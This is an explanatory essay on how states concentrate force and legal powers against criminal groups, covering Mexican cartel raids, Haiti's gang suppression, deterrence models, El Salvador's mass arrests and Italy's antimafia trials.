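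The United States helped find him. The White House confirmed that American intelligence had supported the raid, and the Mexican ministry referred to "complementary information" from US authorities. Mike Vigil, a former chief of international operations at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, told The Telegraph India that most of the information had come from Mexico's own armed forces. The US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, wrote that "the good guys are stronger than the bad guys", which was true in Tapalpa that day.

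Within hours, gunmen were burning vehicles and blocking highways in nearly a dozen states. El Nuevo Día's *Cárteles más poderosos de México se adaptan entre arrestos y luchas* (2026) later put the total at 20 states and more than 70 deaths in a few days. Hugo César Macías Ureña, one of Oseguera's closest associates, coordinated the roadblocks from El Grullo, also in Jalisco. Cera Díaz's *Sacuden al CJNG y rearman mando* reports that, according to the defence secretary, Macías offered 20,000 pesos, roughly $1,100, for every soldier killed. Soldiers found and killed him too.

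This retaliation covered far more ground than the one in Culiacán and achieved less. Oseguera was dead, so the cartel had nobody to free, and it had spread itself thin. If the group in the worked example splits its 4 units among 20 places, it has a fifth of a unit in each, and a local garrison of 2 units outnumbers it ten to one. A thinly spread group can still close highways and empty a city's streets, because burning a bus doesn't require winning a fight. But it probably can't hold them for long against an army that is sending reinforcements.

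Some analysts expected the cartel to break apart, and one former US drug enforcement official predicted "spasms of violence" between factions that could last for years. By late November 2026 that had not happened on any large scale. In June the security secretary, Omar García Harfuch, said the CJNG had kept running with limited violence because its regional leaders had clearly marked territories (Corona 2026, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*). US agencies identify Oseguera's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new leader, and Washington has raised the reward for him from $5 million to $25 million.

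The evidence on how much the cartel has weakened is mixed. According to *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026), a US State Department advisory council found that the cartel had avoided a major internal fight but had launched no large new offensives since February, which might mean that security forces were wearing it down. Five weeks later, *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026) reported that the cartel was gaining ground in the state of Guerrero through alliances with local groups.

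Between February and November the authorities arrested at least 13 alleged senior members in Jalisco alone, according to Récord's *Tras la muerte de 'El Mencho' suman 13 mandos del CJNG detenidos* (2026), which also reported that the cartel was present in at least 28 of Mexico's 32 states. The number of arrests doesn't necessarily show how much the cartel was damaged. David Saucedo, a Mexican security consultant, suspected that the new leader was letting the authorities arrest some of his stepfather's old circle because they were not loyal to him. Mexican officials have not confirmed any internal dispute, but Cera Díaz, citing intelligence sources, reported a struggle between Valencia and another senior figure.

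Sinaloa shows how much force a government can concentrate without ending the violence. In July 2024, El Chapo's sons had Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel, kidnapped and flown across the border into US custody. The cartel split, and its two main factions have been fighting since. About 23 per cent of Mexico's troops are now in the state, according to El Nuevo Día, more than seven times an equal share among Mexico's states. The troops have detained hundreds of members of both factions. Miguel Calderón, of a citizens' public security council in Sinaloa, said the groups had made up for the arrests by recruiting ever younger people.

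Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies organized crime at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought it too early to judge Mexico's strategy as a whole. She said murders had fallen but disappearances and extortion had not, and the authorities had not retaken cartel-held territory or stopped drugs from moving north. The government can send enough soldiers to outnumber the cartels in almost any place it chooses, but it still has no way to keep that advantage everywhere once its soldiers leave.

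### Haiti, where the gap itself closed

Mexican cartels win locally only when the state's strength is elsewhere, but the Haitian state has had little strength anywhere. Haiti has had no president since gunmen killed Jovenel Moïse in July 2021, and it last held parliamentary elections in 2016. Gangs have driven more than 1.3 million of its nearly 12 million people from their homes, as iDNES.cz's *Tvrdý úder haitské policie* reported in November 2026.

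Martissant, a district at the southern entrance to Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, shows how the gap closed. The main road from the capital to the south and west of the country runs through it. In June 2021 two gangs attacked a third there, burned homes and took over the police station. WPXI's *Heavy fighting erupts in Haiti as armed forces fight gangs* reports that the gangs then charged drivers tolls and sometimes shot at passing cars and buses, while aid workers and other travellers turned to back roads. The police launched their first significant operation to retake the district in November 2026, more than five years later, whereas thousands of reinforcements had reached Culiacán within days.

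The gangs did not need to be large for this. Grand Ravine, one of the two that attacked in 2021, has about 300 members, according to Diario Libre's *Fuerza antipandillas despliega tropas para recuperar la Ruta Nacional* (2026), though it also has allies in a wider coalition. A group of that size could win a fight like the one at the toll plaza in Mexico, but Grand Ravine helped to hold a national highway in Haiti for years because no larger force was coming.

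The forces now fighting the gangs are largely foreign. In September 2025 the UN Security Council replaced an earlier Kenyan-led police mission with a Gang Suppression Force. In November 2026 the force had about 2,200 members, fewer than the roughly 3,600 soldiers Mexico used to arrest one man and deal with the consequences. On 18 October, gangs ambushed a patrol near Haiti's capital, and four Salvadoran soldiers from the force went missing. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, responded by sending about 2,500 more troops under his own command. A private American security company, Vectus Global, also works with the Haitian police.

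These additions quickly changed the fighting. Diario Libre's *Fuerza de Supresión de Pandillas anuncia que operaciones en Haití entran en* (2026) reports that by 19 November the Salvadorans had retaken a police substation, the electricity company's central plant and the national football stadium, where they set up a base. The police say that on 19 and 20 November they killed 54 suspected gang members in Martissant without losing an officer. They used about a dozen armoured vehicles and drones carrying explosives. Africanews' *Haiti gang suppression force says it has killed multiple gang members* (2026) reports more than 70 killed but names no source.

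These claims should be treated with caution. The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) found no independent count of the dead and noted that the police had not said which areas they had retaken. Salvadoran troops attacked the main homes of two of Haiti's most powerful gang leaders but killed neither. Experts quoted by WPXI criticized the Salvadorans for acting on their own and said that explosive drones were killing a growing number of innocent people.

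Even in this condition, the Haitian state could lawfully invite an army in, which no gang can do. The Salvadoran troops have no international mandate, but they are in Haiti with the government's consent, and the local police and army work with them. Tilly's test of legitimacy, whether other authorities will back a government's decisions, helps to explain how a state with so little force of its own could obtain more. Such help lasts only as long as its providers agree to it. The Security Council gave its force an initial term of 12 months, and El Salvador's legislature has authorized its contingent in that force until October 2027.

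### What reinforcement and surprise do for each side

Reinforcement is how a state turns total strength into applied strength. In the worked example, suppose the state leaves 1 unit in each of its 50 places and keeps the other 50 in reserve. At m = 1, if the reserve reaches the fight, the state has 51 units against 4 and wins 93 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the state has 1 against 4 and wins 20 per cent of the time. Even a slow and unreliable reserve is therefore better than none, because this plan beats an even spread as long as the reserve arrives in time in more than about 18 per cent of cases, or about 15 per cent at m = 2.

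This also explains why the gunmen in Culiacán burned buses early on. With the roads blocked, the state's reserve had almost no chance of arriving, and for a few hours the state was only as strong as the units already in place. In 2023 the army had aircraft and reaction forces ready before the arrest, so roadblocks could delay the army but not isolate the men holding Guzmán. A criminal group's reinforcements usually live nearby and can come within minutes, but the group has few others to call on. The group therefore has the advantage at first and the state later, provided the state has a reserve to send. For more than five years, Haiti had no reserve that could retake the Martissant district.

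Either side can use surprise to choose where and when to fight, but a group can do so more often because it can pick out an isolated patrol or checkpoint, while the state has to guard them all. The ambush of 18 October in Haiti and the attack on the toll plaza both worked this way. The ambush also led to the deployment of 2,500 foreign soldiers, so winning a fight by surprise can leave a group facing a stronger enemy.

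A state uses surprise to become the stronger side in one place, by finding one man and arriving with more force than his guards can match. The advantage ends once the group has gathered its gunmen, and in 2019 the first shots came 20 minutes after the troops reached the house. The government kept Guzmán in 2023 partly because it got him onto a plane. A single corrupt officer can also ruin the surprise by leaking the plan. Even a well-prepared raid can miss its target, as an army special forces operation did in the state of Michoacán in August (Bonello, 2026, *CJNG Regional Boss 'Tío Lako' Evades Capture Once More*).

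But a state can usually fail and try again. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, the target has about a 13 per cent chance of escaping five times in a row. Guzmán escaped in 2019 and stayed free for a little over three years. Repeated attempts work better against a person than against an organization, which can replace a leader who is jailed or killed. Two months after Oseguera's death, Mexican forces arrested one of the two men most likely to succeed him, leaving the other in charge.

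## Why states hold back strength, and what happens when they do not

Governments that can outnumber a criminal group in almost any one place seldom try to eliminate it everywhere. They don't have enough police, courts and prison cells to punish every offence, and a crackdown on every group at once can lead to more killing. El Salvador is the main recent exception. Since 2022 it has jailed more than 1% of its people, and its gangs have largely vanished from the streets.

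### More offences than the police can punish

Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of public policy, argued that crime can stay high simply because it is already high. Suppose a city's police can punish 100 offences a year, and an offender gains 1 from each offence and loses 5 if punished. The chance of punishment depends on how many other people offend.

| People offending | Chance of punishment | Expected cost | Net gain from offending |
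|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 5 | −4 |
| 250 | 40% | 2 | −1 |
| 500 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.25 | +0.75 |

Offending is worthwhile only when more than 500 people do it, so the number of offenders grows above that threshold and shrinks below it. The same police budget can therefore lead to 2,000 offences a year or almost none, depending on how many offenders the city started with. In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) called this enforcement overload "swamping" and compared offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers.

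A city can move from high crime to low crime with only a temporary increase in policing. If 2,000 people are offending, the police need to punish more than 400 a year to make crime not worth the risk, but they can normally punish only 100. Once fewer than 500 people offend, 100 punishments a year are enough. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) adds that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the total amount of punishment, because people who expect to be punished are less likely to offend.

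Police who cannot quadruple their capacity can concentrate it on fewer offenders. If they use all 100 punishments on one group of 400, each member has a one-in-four chance of being punished and faces an expected loss of 1.25 against a gain of 1. When the group stops offending, the police can turn to the next 400, provided everyone in the first group knows the police would deal with a relapse before anything else. Meanwhile, the other 1,600 can offend without risk.

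In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman used an example to explain why an order of priority works. Al and Bob can each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty for breaking it, but the authorities can punish only one of them per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of the penalty. The expected cost is $7.50, less than the cost of complying, so both break it. If the authorities announce that they will always punish Al first, Al complies. Bob would then be certain to be punished if he broke the rule, so he complies too, and the authorities never have to punish anyone.

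The argument assumes that people weigh costs and benefits, but Kleiman thought many offenders were impulsive, short-sighted and badly informed. He concluded that it matters more that punishment is swift and predictable than that it is severe, and that police should tell likely offenders directly what they will not tolerate. His favourite example was HOPE, a probation programme that punished each violation with a quick, short jail stay. But in a trial at four American sites, published in 2016, Lattimore and colleagues found no clear reduction in new arrests.

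The Mexican state looks overloaded on almost any measure. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Mexico commit more than 30 million crimes a year, by the national victimization survey, and that the state imprisons about 120,000 people, mostly for minor offences, or one for every 250 crimes. In 2022, 96 per cent of murders went unpunished.

But cartel members act together rather than each deciding alone whether to offend. A cartel can overload the police on purpose, as the gunmen in Culiacán did when they burned buses all over the city, and it can bribe its way out of the punishments that remain. It also has a name, leaders and a reputation, so a government can threaten it as a whole, which it cannot do with 2,000 unconnected burglars.

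### Hitting violent groups harder

Under conditional repression, the state applies an order of priority to whole organizations, hitting a group harder when the group uses violence. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing developed the idea to explain why cartels fight governments at all. Rebels hope to win, and about a quarter of the civil wars in which they tried to take over the central government ended in rebel victory. Cartels don't want to run the country, and fighting the government leads it to send soldiers against them.

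*The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing, 2014) argues that cartels fight to change how officials treat them. Sometimes they want a new law, as Pablo Escobar did when he carried out bombings in Colombia to stop the government extraditing traffickers to the United States. More often they want cheaper bribes. An officer who can arrest a trafficker can demand a bribe not to, and the trafficker can lower the price by threatening to kill the officer. Colombians called the officer's choice between a bribe and death *plata o plomo*, silver or lead.

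A crackdown can therefore increase violence. Suppose a cartel that keeps quiet pays 10 in bribes. If it threatens officers, it pays only 4 in bribes plus 2 for gunmen, so violence saves it 4. The government then cracks down on everyone equally, which lets officers charge double. Keeping quiet now costs 20, while violence costs 8 in bribes and 2 for gunmen, so violence saves 10. An extra penalty of 5 for violent groups would have kept the cartel quiet before the crackdown, but afterwards the penalty has to be more than 10. In Lessing's model, if the state treats violent groups harshly enough compared with non-violent ones, keeping quiet is always the better choice, however strong or weak the state is overall.

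Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which ruled for most of the twentieth century, had a corrupt version of this system. The party's political police collected a share of the traffickers' profits and punished those who caused trouble. Traffickers paid large bribes, and there was little violence. The system broke down as the PRI lost local, state and finally national elections, because different parties then controlled different police forces and nobody could enforce common rules.

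President Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006, sent in the army and promised to pursue all cartels "without distinctions". He divided the most wanted leaders among the army, the navy and the federal police, which competed to catch them. No agency had a reason to go after the most violent group first. Attacks between cartels and the state rose about ninefold in six years. Lessing's later book, *Making Peace in Drug Wars*, estimates that cartel violence killed some 75,000 people in that period and argues that the next president, Enrique Peña Nieto, promised to change the approach but quietly kept it.

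In Rio de Janeiro, by contrast, the police had long raided the favelas, the city's poor hillside settlements, without caring much whether the traffickers there resisted. Giving up without a fight therefore offered traffickers little safety. Police there killed more than eight non-white people for every one they wounded, whereas officers who shoot only in self-defence should wound more people than they kill. Of 230 traffickers in one study, 73.5 per cent reported violence by the police, while only 53 per cent had ever been arrested.

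In 2008 the state government began announcing its operations in advance, so that traffickers could flee or put away their guns. It then stationed permanent police units in the favelas and told them to put preventing violence ahead of stopping drug sales. In 2010 a force of 2,700 police and soldiers entered Alemão, the main stronghold of Rio's largest trafficking group, where estimates of the number of armed men ranged from 500 to more than 1,000. The operation took a few hours, and three people died. A year later the security forces took Rocinha, the city's largest favela, without firing a shot, and by 2012 violence between traffickers and the state had fallen by 68 per cent.

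The Rio programme also brought in far more police, so the case cannot separate the effect of the conditions from that of the extra officers. Lessing's best evidence is that the traffickers changed their behaviour within months, too early for the new units to have won over residents who had suffered decades of police brutality. The gains didn't last. According to InSight Crime, politicians wanted the units in more and more favelas, which spread the police too thinly, and violence and police abuses returned.

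In Colombia, the government of César Gaviria, elected in 1990, offered leniency to traffickers who surrendered, in effect forgiving past violence in exchange for peace. Escobar gave himself up after a constitutional assembly banned extradition, and the bombings stopped. But his violence had won him the law he wanted, and the peace collapsed when he escaped from prison. Police killed him after hunting him for a year and a half. Colombia later went after the most prominent and troublesome traffickers first, which a former American drug enforcement official described to Lessing as "mowing the lawn".

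All three cases concern violence against the state, but about 88 per cent of Mexico's drug-related murders were between cartels. Lessing thinks governments could use the same method against murder, extortion or the recruitment of children, as long as they choose one offence and draw what he calls a bright line around it. They seldom do, because separate police forces are hard to coordinate and a policy that goes easier on peaceful drug dealers looks like a deal with criminals. José Beltrame, Rio's security secretary at the time, was unusual in defending such a policy openly. When television showed drugs on sale in an occupied favela, he replied that disarming the dealers was worth far more than stopping the sale of a few packets of cocaine.

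In *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (Rojas, 2023), the mathematician Raúl Rojas rejects this kind of tolerance for Mexico, which recorded 32,223 murders in 2022. He criticized as illusory a government policy of leaving cartels alone unless they attacked the army or killed too many civilians. A supporter of conditional repression could answer that leniency isn't conditional without a clear threat behind it, but that doesn't help people whom a quiet group extorts.

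### What more arrests would do in Mexico

Even a government that wanted to break up every cartel would have to arrest people faster than the cartels replaced them. In *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (*Science*, 2023), Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope tried to work out whether this was possible. Nobody has a membership list, so they inferred the cartels' size from the number of members they lost.

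They took yearly figures for murders, missing people and imprisonments from 2012 to 2021 and smoothed them into weekly ones. They assumed that 10 per cent of the dead and missing were cartel members killed by rivals and that 5 per cent of the people sent to prison were members. This gave 50,000 deaths and 55,000 imprisonments over the decade. A database compiled from newspapers and blogs supplied 150 cartels active in 2020, with the states in which they fought or cooperated. Each cartel's size then changes according to one equation:

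change in C_i = ρC_i − η(C_i / C) − θC_i × Σ(C_j S_ij) − ωC_i²

C_i is the size of one cartel and C is the size of all of them together. The first term is recruitment, which grows with the cartel because members bring in new members. The second is arrests. The third is killings by rivals, summed over every other cartel j. S_ij is larger when two groups fight in more states and smaller when the victim has more allies. The last term covers the quarrels and desertions that limit very large groups. The researchers chose the values of ρ, η, θ and ω that best reproduced the recorded deaths and imprisonments.

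The model's arrest term also produces a form of enforcement overload. In it, the state imprisons about 110 cartel members a week however many there are, so each member's risk of prison falls as the cartels grow. That risk was about 5 per cent a year in 2012, when the model puts membership at 115,000, and a little over 3 per cent in 2022, with 175,000 members.

The estimate of 175,000 has a range of 160,000 to 185,000. In 2021 the cartels recruited about 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to killings and 5,700 to prison, a net gain of about 7,000. The study concluded that they must recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. But its 2021 figures suggest a lower threshold, because killings and arrests together removed about 235 people a week. The cartels recruited about 370 a week that year, which was enough to grow.

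The model then projected four scenarios from 2022. If recruitment stopped completely, violence would still take three years to return to its 2012 level. The results for 2027 in the other three scenarios were as follows.

| Scenario | Weekly cartel deaths, against 2022 | Cartel members, against 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | +40% | +26% |
| Arrests double | +8% | +6% |
| Recruitment halves | −25% | −11% |

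In the study's model, doubling arrests leaves about 23 per cent fewer deaths and 16 per cent fewer cartel members in 2027 than if nothing changes. According to the study's summary, more arrests would increase both murders and membership, but that is true only in comparison with 2022. More arrests slow the cartels' growth, and nothing in the model's equation makes arrests cause that growth.

The two policies also differ in size, since doubling arrests removes 110 more people a week while halving recruitment keeps out more than 180. Per person removed or kept out, they reduce deaths and membership by roughly similar amounts. The case for prevention therefore depends on whether it is cheaper or easier to keep a young man out of a cartel than to convict him afterwards, which the model doesn't address. Rojas also asked why the study treated the two as alternatives, since a government can do both.

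His more serious objection was that the number of members cannot be worked out from the losses. The model requires a figure for how many people the cartels recruit, but 1,000 recruits could be 1 per cent of 100,000 members or 2 per cent of 50,000. In his view the starting figure of 115,000 was a guess, and so were the shares of deaths and imprisonments assigned to cartels. The researchers got their range by varying those shares, but only within narrow limits. The policy conclusion depends on the membership figure. If the cartels had only 50,000 members, the same 5,700 arrests would remove more than a tenth of them every year, and doubling the arrests would weaken the cartels much more.

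Cartels recruit successfully even though they pay junior members little. Records that Mexican authorities allegedly found in the cabin of El Mencho, the CJNG leader killed in February, showed that junior members earned as little as $140 a week. Prieto-Curiel points out in *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that this is still at least 50 per cent above the minimum wage. He proposes reducing recruitment through targeted social and rehabilitation programmes and penalties for joining.

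### How much it would cost

The 2025 paper by Prieto-Curiel and a larger group puts prices on these choices. It considers Mexico's two largest cartels, with about 25,000 members each. The state's budget is $11.1 billion a year, of which $8.84 billion goes on cash payments to 10.7 million vulnerable people and the rest on security against the two cartels. Higher payments reduce recruitment and more security spending increases arrests, but each extra dollar achieves less than the last. The model counts every murder between the cartels as a loss of $3.3 million and every member as doing $580,000 of other damage a year. It then uses a method called optimal control to look for the spending plan that minimizes the total cost over time, including the spending itself.

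On the present budget, even the best division of the money cuts the total cost over 30 years by only 0.8 per cent, and the cartels keep growing. Spending it all on either social programmes or security is worse. Social programmes alone would cut recruitment by about 6 per cent but end arrests, while security alone would raise arrests by 120 per cent but also raise recruitment by 26 per cent.

In the model, removing the budget limit raises cash payments to about three times their present level, and raises security spending more than sevenfold at once and about sixteenfold within ten years. Murders between the two cartels halve in three years and fall by 90 per cent in a little over eight, while the other damage takes about 14 years to fall as far. Spending on this scale is enough to move the country from the high-violence outcome to the low-violence one, as in Kleiman's argument. Cutting cartel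 murders by 95 per cent within a year would cost more than $2 trillion, which is more than Mexico's annual GDP.

These results change the emphasis of the *Science* study, since the largest increase is now in security. Even the best plan saves only 11 per cent of the total cost over 30 years, and an elected government would pay most of the bill years before the benefits arrived, so it might reasonably not try. The result depends on the figure of $580,000 of damage per member, which came from a broad estimate of what violence costs Mexico. A much lower figure would justify much less spending. The paper also leaves out corruption, weak courts and the time it takes to train police. Mexico has room to spend more, as it devoted 0.63 per cent of GDP to justice and domestic security in 2021, about a quarter of what other Latin American countries spent.

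### Removing the leaders

Arresting a few leaders takes far fewer resources than arresting tens of thousands of members, and Calderón's government prioritized it partly because Colombian officials recommended it. The conventional view was that Colombia had won its war once the heads of the big cartels were dead or in prison. Two 2015 studies examined what happened next in Mexico.

*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, by the economist Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles and colleagues, compared municipalities where the authorities had captured or killed a cartel figure with similar places where they had not. Violence rose after the authorities removed a leader. Most of the increase in cartel-related killings came in the first six months, but murders among the rest of the population stayed higher for longer. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase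 violence only in places on the trafficking routes. The authors suggested that gunmen who lose their boss may turn to robbery and extortion, which would explain why other residents suffered for longer.

Melissa Dell, an economist at Harvard, studied crackdowns more broadly in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*. Mayors from Calderón's party, the PAN, were more likely to cooperate with his campaign, so she compared towns where the PAN had narrowly won with towns where it had narrowly lost, which should otherwise be much alike. After a PAN victory, the chance of a drug-related murder in a given month was about 8 percentage points higher, a large effect when the average was about 6 per cent. Most of the victims were involved in the drug trade, and the pattern was consistent with rival groups trying to seize territory from a weakened one. Traffickers also moved their shipments to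 other towns, some of which became more violent.

This outcome is likely in the drug trade because customers still want to buy. Lessing notes that when the state weakens one trafficking group, its competitors usually gain. Dell's finding means that a government which removes a leader but cannot control the territory afterwards should expect a fight over it. This is no reason to leave cartel leaders alone, since a policy of never arresting them would reward whoever reached the top. In the 2025 model, splitting a cartel reduces its other harms but often raises murders enough to cancel nearly all the benefit.

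### El Salvador's mass arrests

El Salvador went after gang members broadly instead of starting with leaders or the most violent groups. After gangs killed 87 people between 25 and 27 March 2022, the legislature declared a state of exception, an emergency regime that suspends some constitutional rights. It was meant to last 30 days, but the legislature kept renewing it. Police no longer had to tell people why they were under arrest or give them immediate access to a lawyer, and could hold them for 15 days before a court hearing instead of three. New laws raised the sentence for gang membership to between 20 and 30 years and later let prosecutors try up to 900 people together.

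By March 2025 the government had counted about 85,000 arrests in a country of some six million people. The official murder rate was over 100 per 100,000 people in 2015, one of the highest in the world. It had already fallen to 18 by 2021, then dropped to 7.8 in 2022 and 1.9 in 2024. Residents could cross between neighbourhoods that the gangs had controlled without fear, and shopkeepers stopped paying extortion.

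The exact figures are open to doubt because the government does not count people whom the police kill in reported gunfights or people who die in prison, and critics say it also leaves out bodies found in unmarked graves. But even if the true number of murders in 2024 was twice the official 114, the rate would have been under 4 per 100,000 people, so the undercount cannot explain most of the fall.

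Most of the decline since 2015 came before the mass arrests, however, and conditional repression may explain part of it. In December 2021 the US Treasury accused officials in President Nayib Bukele's government of giving gang leaders money and prison privileges in return for fewer murders and political support. Bukele denied it. The Salvadoran news outlet El Faro later published recordings suggesting that the killings of March 2022 followed the breakdown of such a deal. A truce in 2012 had also reduced murders sharply, but it was unpopular, and violence rose to new highs when it ended.

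By mid-2024, the Salvadoran human rights group Cristosal had documented 261 deaths in custody during the crackdown, and some of the bodies showed signs of beating. Bukele himself said that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Judges could hold detainees for years before trial on little evidence, often an anonymous tip or a tattoo, so nobody knows how many innocent people remain in prison.

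In Kleiman's terms, El Salvador raised its capacity for punishment far above the tipping point by removing the need to prove individual cases. Mass arrests had failed there in 2003 and 2004, when police rounded up thousands of young men under an "iron fist" policy and judges freed most of them for lack of evidence. By 2022 Bukele's party controlled the legislature and had replaced the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional court, so few officials could order releases. The state also arrested more people than most earlier estimates had counted as gang members, which left few members free to recruit others.

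The gangs were also easier targets than Mexican cartels. They lived mainly on extortion in known neighbourhoods, and many older members had gang tattoos. Salvadoran investigators had estimated the yearly income of MS-13, the largest gang, at about $31 million, roughly one four-hundredth of the UN's figure for Mexican groups' drug revenue. When the police removed an extortionist, his victims did not look for another, whereas drug users look for a new dealer.

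The gangs mostly did not fight back, although Lessing's theory suggests they should have, since they faced prison whatever they did. Part of the reason may be that the state already held many of their leaders. In April 2022 Bukele threatened to stop feeding imprisoned gang members if those outside took revenge. The threat was a brutal form of conditional repression, even though the arrests did not depend on what the detainees had done.

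A government that copied El Salvador might have no more people to arrest, but it would have difficulty identifying them. By Rojas's calculation from the *Science* estimate, Mexico has about 1.3 cartel members per 1,000 inhabitants, while El Salvador arrested about 14 people per 1,000. El Salvador made up for poor information by arresting very widely, and the same arrest rate in Mexico would mean 1.8 million prisoners. Mexican cartels also have the money and weapons to resist, and foreign customers who will pay whoever replaces them.

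Results in other countries have been weaker. Honduras, which has the same two main gangs as El Salvador, suspended some rights in December 2022, and its murder rate fell, but much more slowly than El Salvador's. Ecuador, whose gangs live largely off the cocaine trade, declared an "internal armed conflict" against them in January 2024 and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. Murders fell that year, then rose to a record high in 2025.

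## Legal powers that turn resources into evidence

Most governments could not do what El Salvador did, because their courts free people whom prosecutors cannot prove guilty. Police may know who runs a mafia family and still have no case against him. More money and more officers help only if they produce evidence that a judge will accept, and the people who hold that evidence are usually other criminals or frightened neighbours. Since 1970 the United States and Italy have given their investigators legal powers to obtain that evidence. A criminal group can also tap a phone or threaten a witness, but it has to do so in secret and cannot use what it learns in court.

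### Listening, questioning and following money

To get a wiretap, an Italian prosecutor normally has to convince a judge that there are serious indications of a crime and that the wiretap is indispensable. The permission lasts 15 days unless the judge renews it. Since 1991, prosecutors in organized crime cases have had to show only sufficient indications and a real need, and the first permission lasts 40 days. The recordings can be used as evidence, and the risk of being recorded makes a criminal group harder to run because its leaders have to stay off the telephone. Bernardo Provenzano, who led the Sicilian mafia, Cosa Nostra, while in hiding, gave his orders on small typed notes carried by couriers, and the police found him in 2006 by following a parcel of clean laundry.

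American prosecutors can also force a reluctant witness to choose between talking and jail. If he invokes his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, a court can bar the government from using his answers against him. He then has no legal ground for silence, and a judge can jail him for contempt if he still refuses. This fails against witnesses who would rather go to jail than betray their friends. Joseph Bonanno, a retired New York boss, described the American Mafia's ruling Commission in his 1983 autobiography but refused to repeat the account under oath, and he spent 14 months in jail at the age of 80.

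Banks supply information without putting a witness at risk. Since 1970, American law has required them to report large cash transactions, now those above $10,000. Italian banks must report any transaction that looks suspicious, whatever its size. The banks pay most of the cost of this monitoring. A single report can lead investigators to an account they did not know about.

Extradition matters most for criminals who have already corrupted or frightened the courts in their own country. A trafficker can bribe a judge at home much more easily than one in Chicago, which is why Escobar fought extradition so hard. Mexico sent Ovidio Guzmán to the United States in September 2023, eight months after his second arrest, and he pleaded guilty there in 2025. Each extradition requires another government's consent, so it is also an example of the legitimacy Tilly described.

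### Making membership a crime

Before the 1980s the Italian state put the Sicilian mafia on trial several times and mostly lost. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) describes three trials that opened in the late 1960s. In a heroin case, the court acquitted everyone. A case against 114 people produced ten convictions. In the third, all 64 defendants from the town of Corleone went free, although the charges concerned a feud with more than 50 murders. Somebody had tampered with the evidence, few outsiders would risk their lives by testifying, and no mafioso had yet turned against the organization.

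In 1973 a mafioso named Leonardo Vitale began to talk. People dismissed him as mentally disturbed, and the mafia later killed him. Italy's parliamentary antimafia commission, in *Collaboratori e testimoni di giustizia* (2020), called this the first institutional failure in the treatment of cooperating mafiosi.

Part of the problem was the law. Italy punished ordinary criminal associations, but many judges did not regard the mafia as one. Pio La Torre, a Sicilian member of parliament, proposed a new offence in 1980. The mafia murdered him in April 1982 and, that September, killed Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, the general the government had sent to Palermo. Parliament passed the law ten days later. Article 416-bis of the penal code now defines a mafia-type association by its use of intimidation and the silence this produces, and makes belonging to one a crime. The group's aims may even be legal,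 such as winning a road contract, if it wins because competitors are too scared to bid. According to Acconcia and colleagues, courts convicted 5,443 people under the article between 1982 and 2001, more than 93 per cent of them in Sicily, Campania, Puglia and Calabria.

The same law let courts take property without first convicting the owner. In these "preventive proceedings", a court considers whether someone probably belongs to a mafia and whether his wealth is out of proportion to his declared income. If so, he has to show that he acquired it lawfully. A boss in prison can still run his family and pay arrested members' lawyers as long as he keeps his building company, so taking the company may hurt the group more than adding a year to his sentence.

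Preventive confiscation is slow. Ministero della Giustizia's *Relazione semestrale al Parlamento sui beni sequestrati e confiscati* (2026) counts 24,251 assets confiscated in preventive proceedings from 2021 to 2025, but only 2,813 of those confiscations, fewer than one in eight, were final. The number of assets in newly registered proceedings fell by 46 per cent, from 10,323 in 2021 to 5,563 in 2025, though late data entry by the courts may explain some of the fall. The ministry counts flats, cars and companies, so its figures don't measure how much losing them weakened the mafias.

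### The maxi trial

Prosecutors first used the new offence on a large scale in Palermo, where investigating magistrates had formed the Antimafia Pool. *Once upon a time in Palermo* (2022), a study by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, dates the pool to 1980. That year the mafia shot the prosecutor Gaetano Costa after he signed charges that nearly all his colleagues had refused to sign, against 55 members of a heroin network. The magistrates in the pool shared their files and signed one another's orders, so killing one of them no longer destroyed a case. A car bomb killed the pool's head, Rocco Chinnici, in 1983, and his successor carried on with the same files.

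The evidence came from a civil war within the mafia. A faction from Corleone under Salvatore Riina killed hundreds of its rivals in the early 1980s. Tommaso Buscetta, who was on the losing side, lost two sons, a brother and several other relatives. Brazil extradited him in 1984, and he talked to the magistrate Giovanni Falcone for 45 days. He described how Cosa Nostra worked, including a Commission of leading mafiosi that settled disputes and made important decisions. Falcone concluded that Cosa Nostra was a single hierarchy whose leaders could be held responsible for crimes committed on its behalf, an argument known as the Buscetta theorem. Salvatore Contorno, a mafioso who had refused to cooperate, agreed to do so after Buscetta did, and within a week the magistrates had issued 127 arrest warrants.

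The trial opened in February 1986 in a missile-resistant courtroom built beside Palermo's prison. Two reserve judges sat through the hearings in case anything happened to the presiding judge. The charges against some 475 defendants, more than a hundred of them still at large, included 120 murders. On 16 December 1987, after 35 days of deliberation, the court convicted 338 people and acquitted 114, according to MicroMega's *Maxiprocesso, quarant'anni dopo* (2026). It sentenced 19 of them to life and the others to a total of 2,665 years in prison. Time's *Italy Hitting Back Sentences for 338 mafiosi*, written soon after the verdict, gives the same totals, but Acconcia and colleagues report 360 convictions among 474 defendants.

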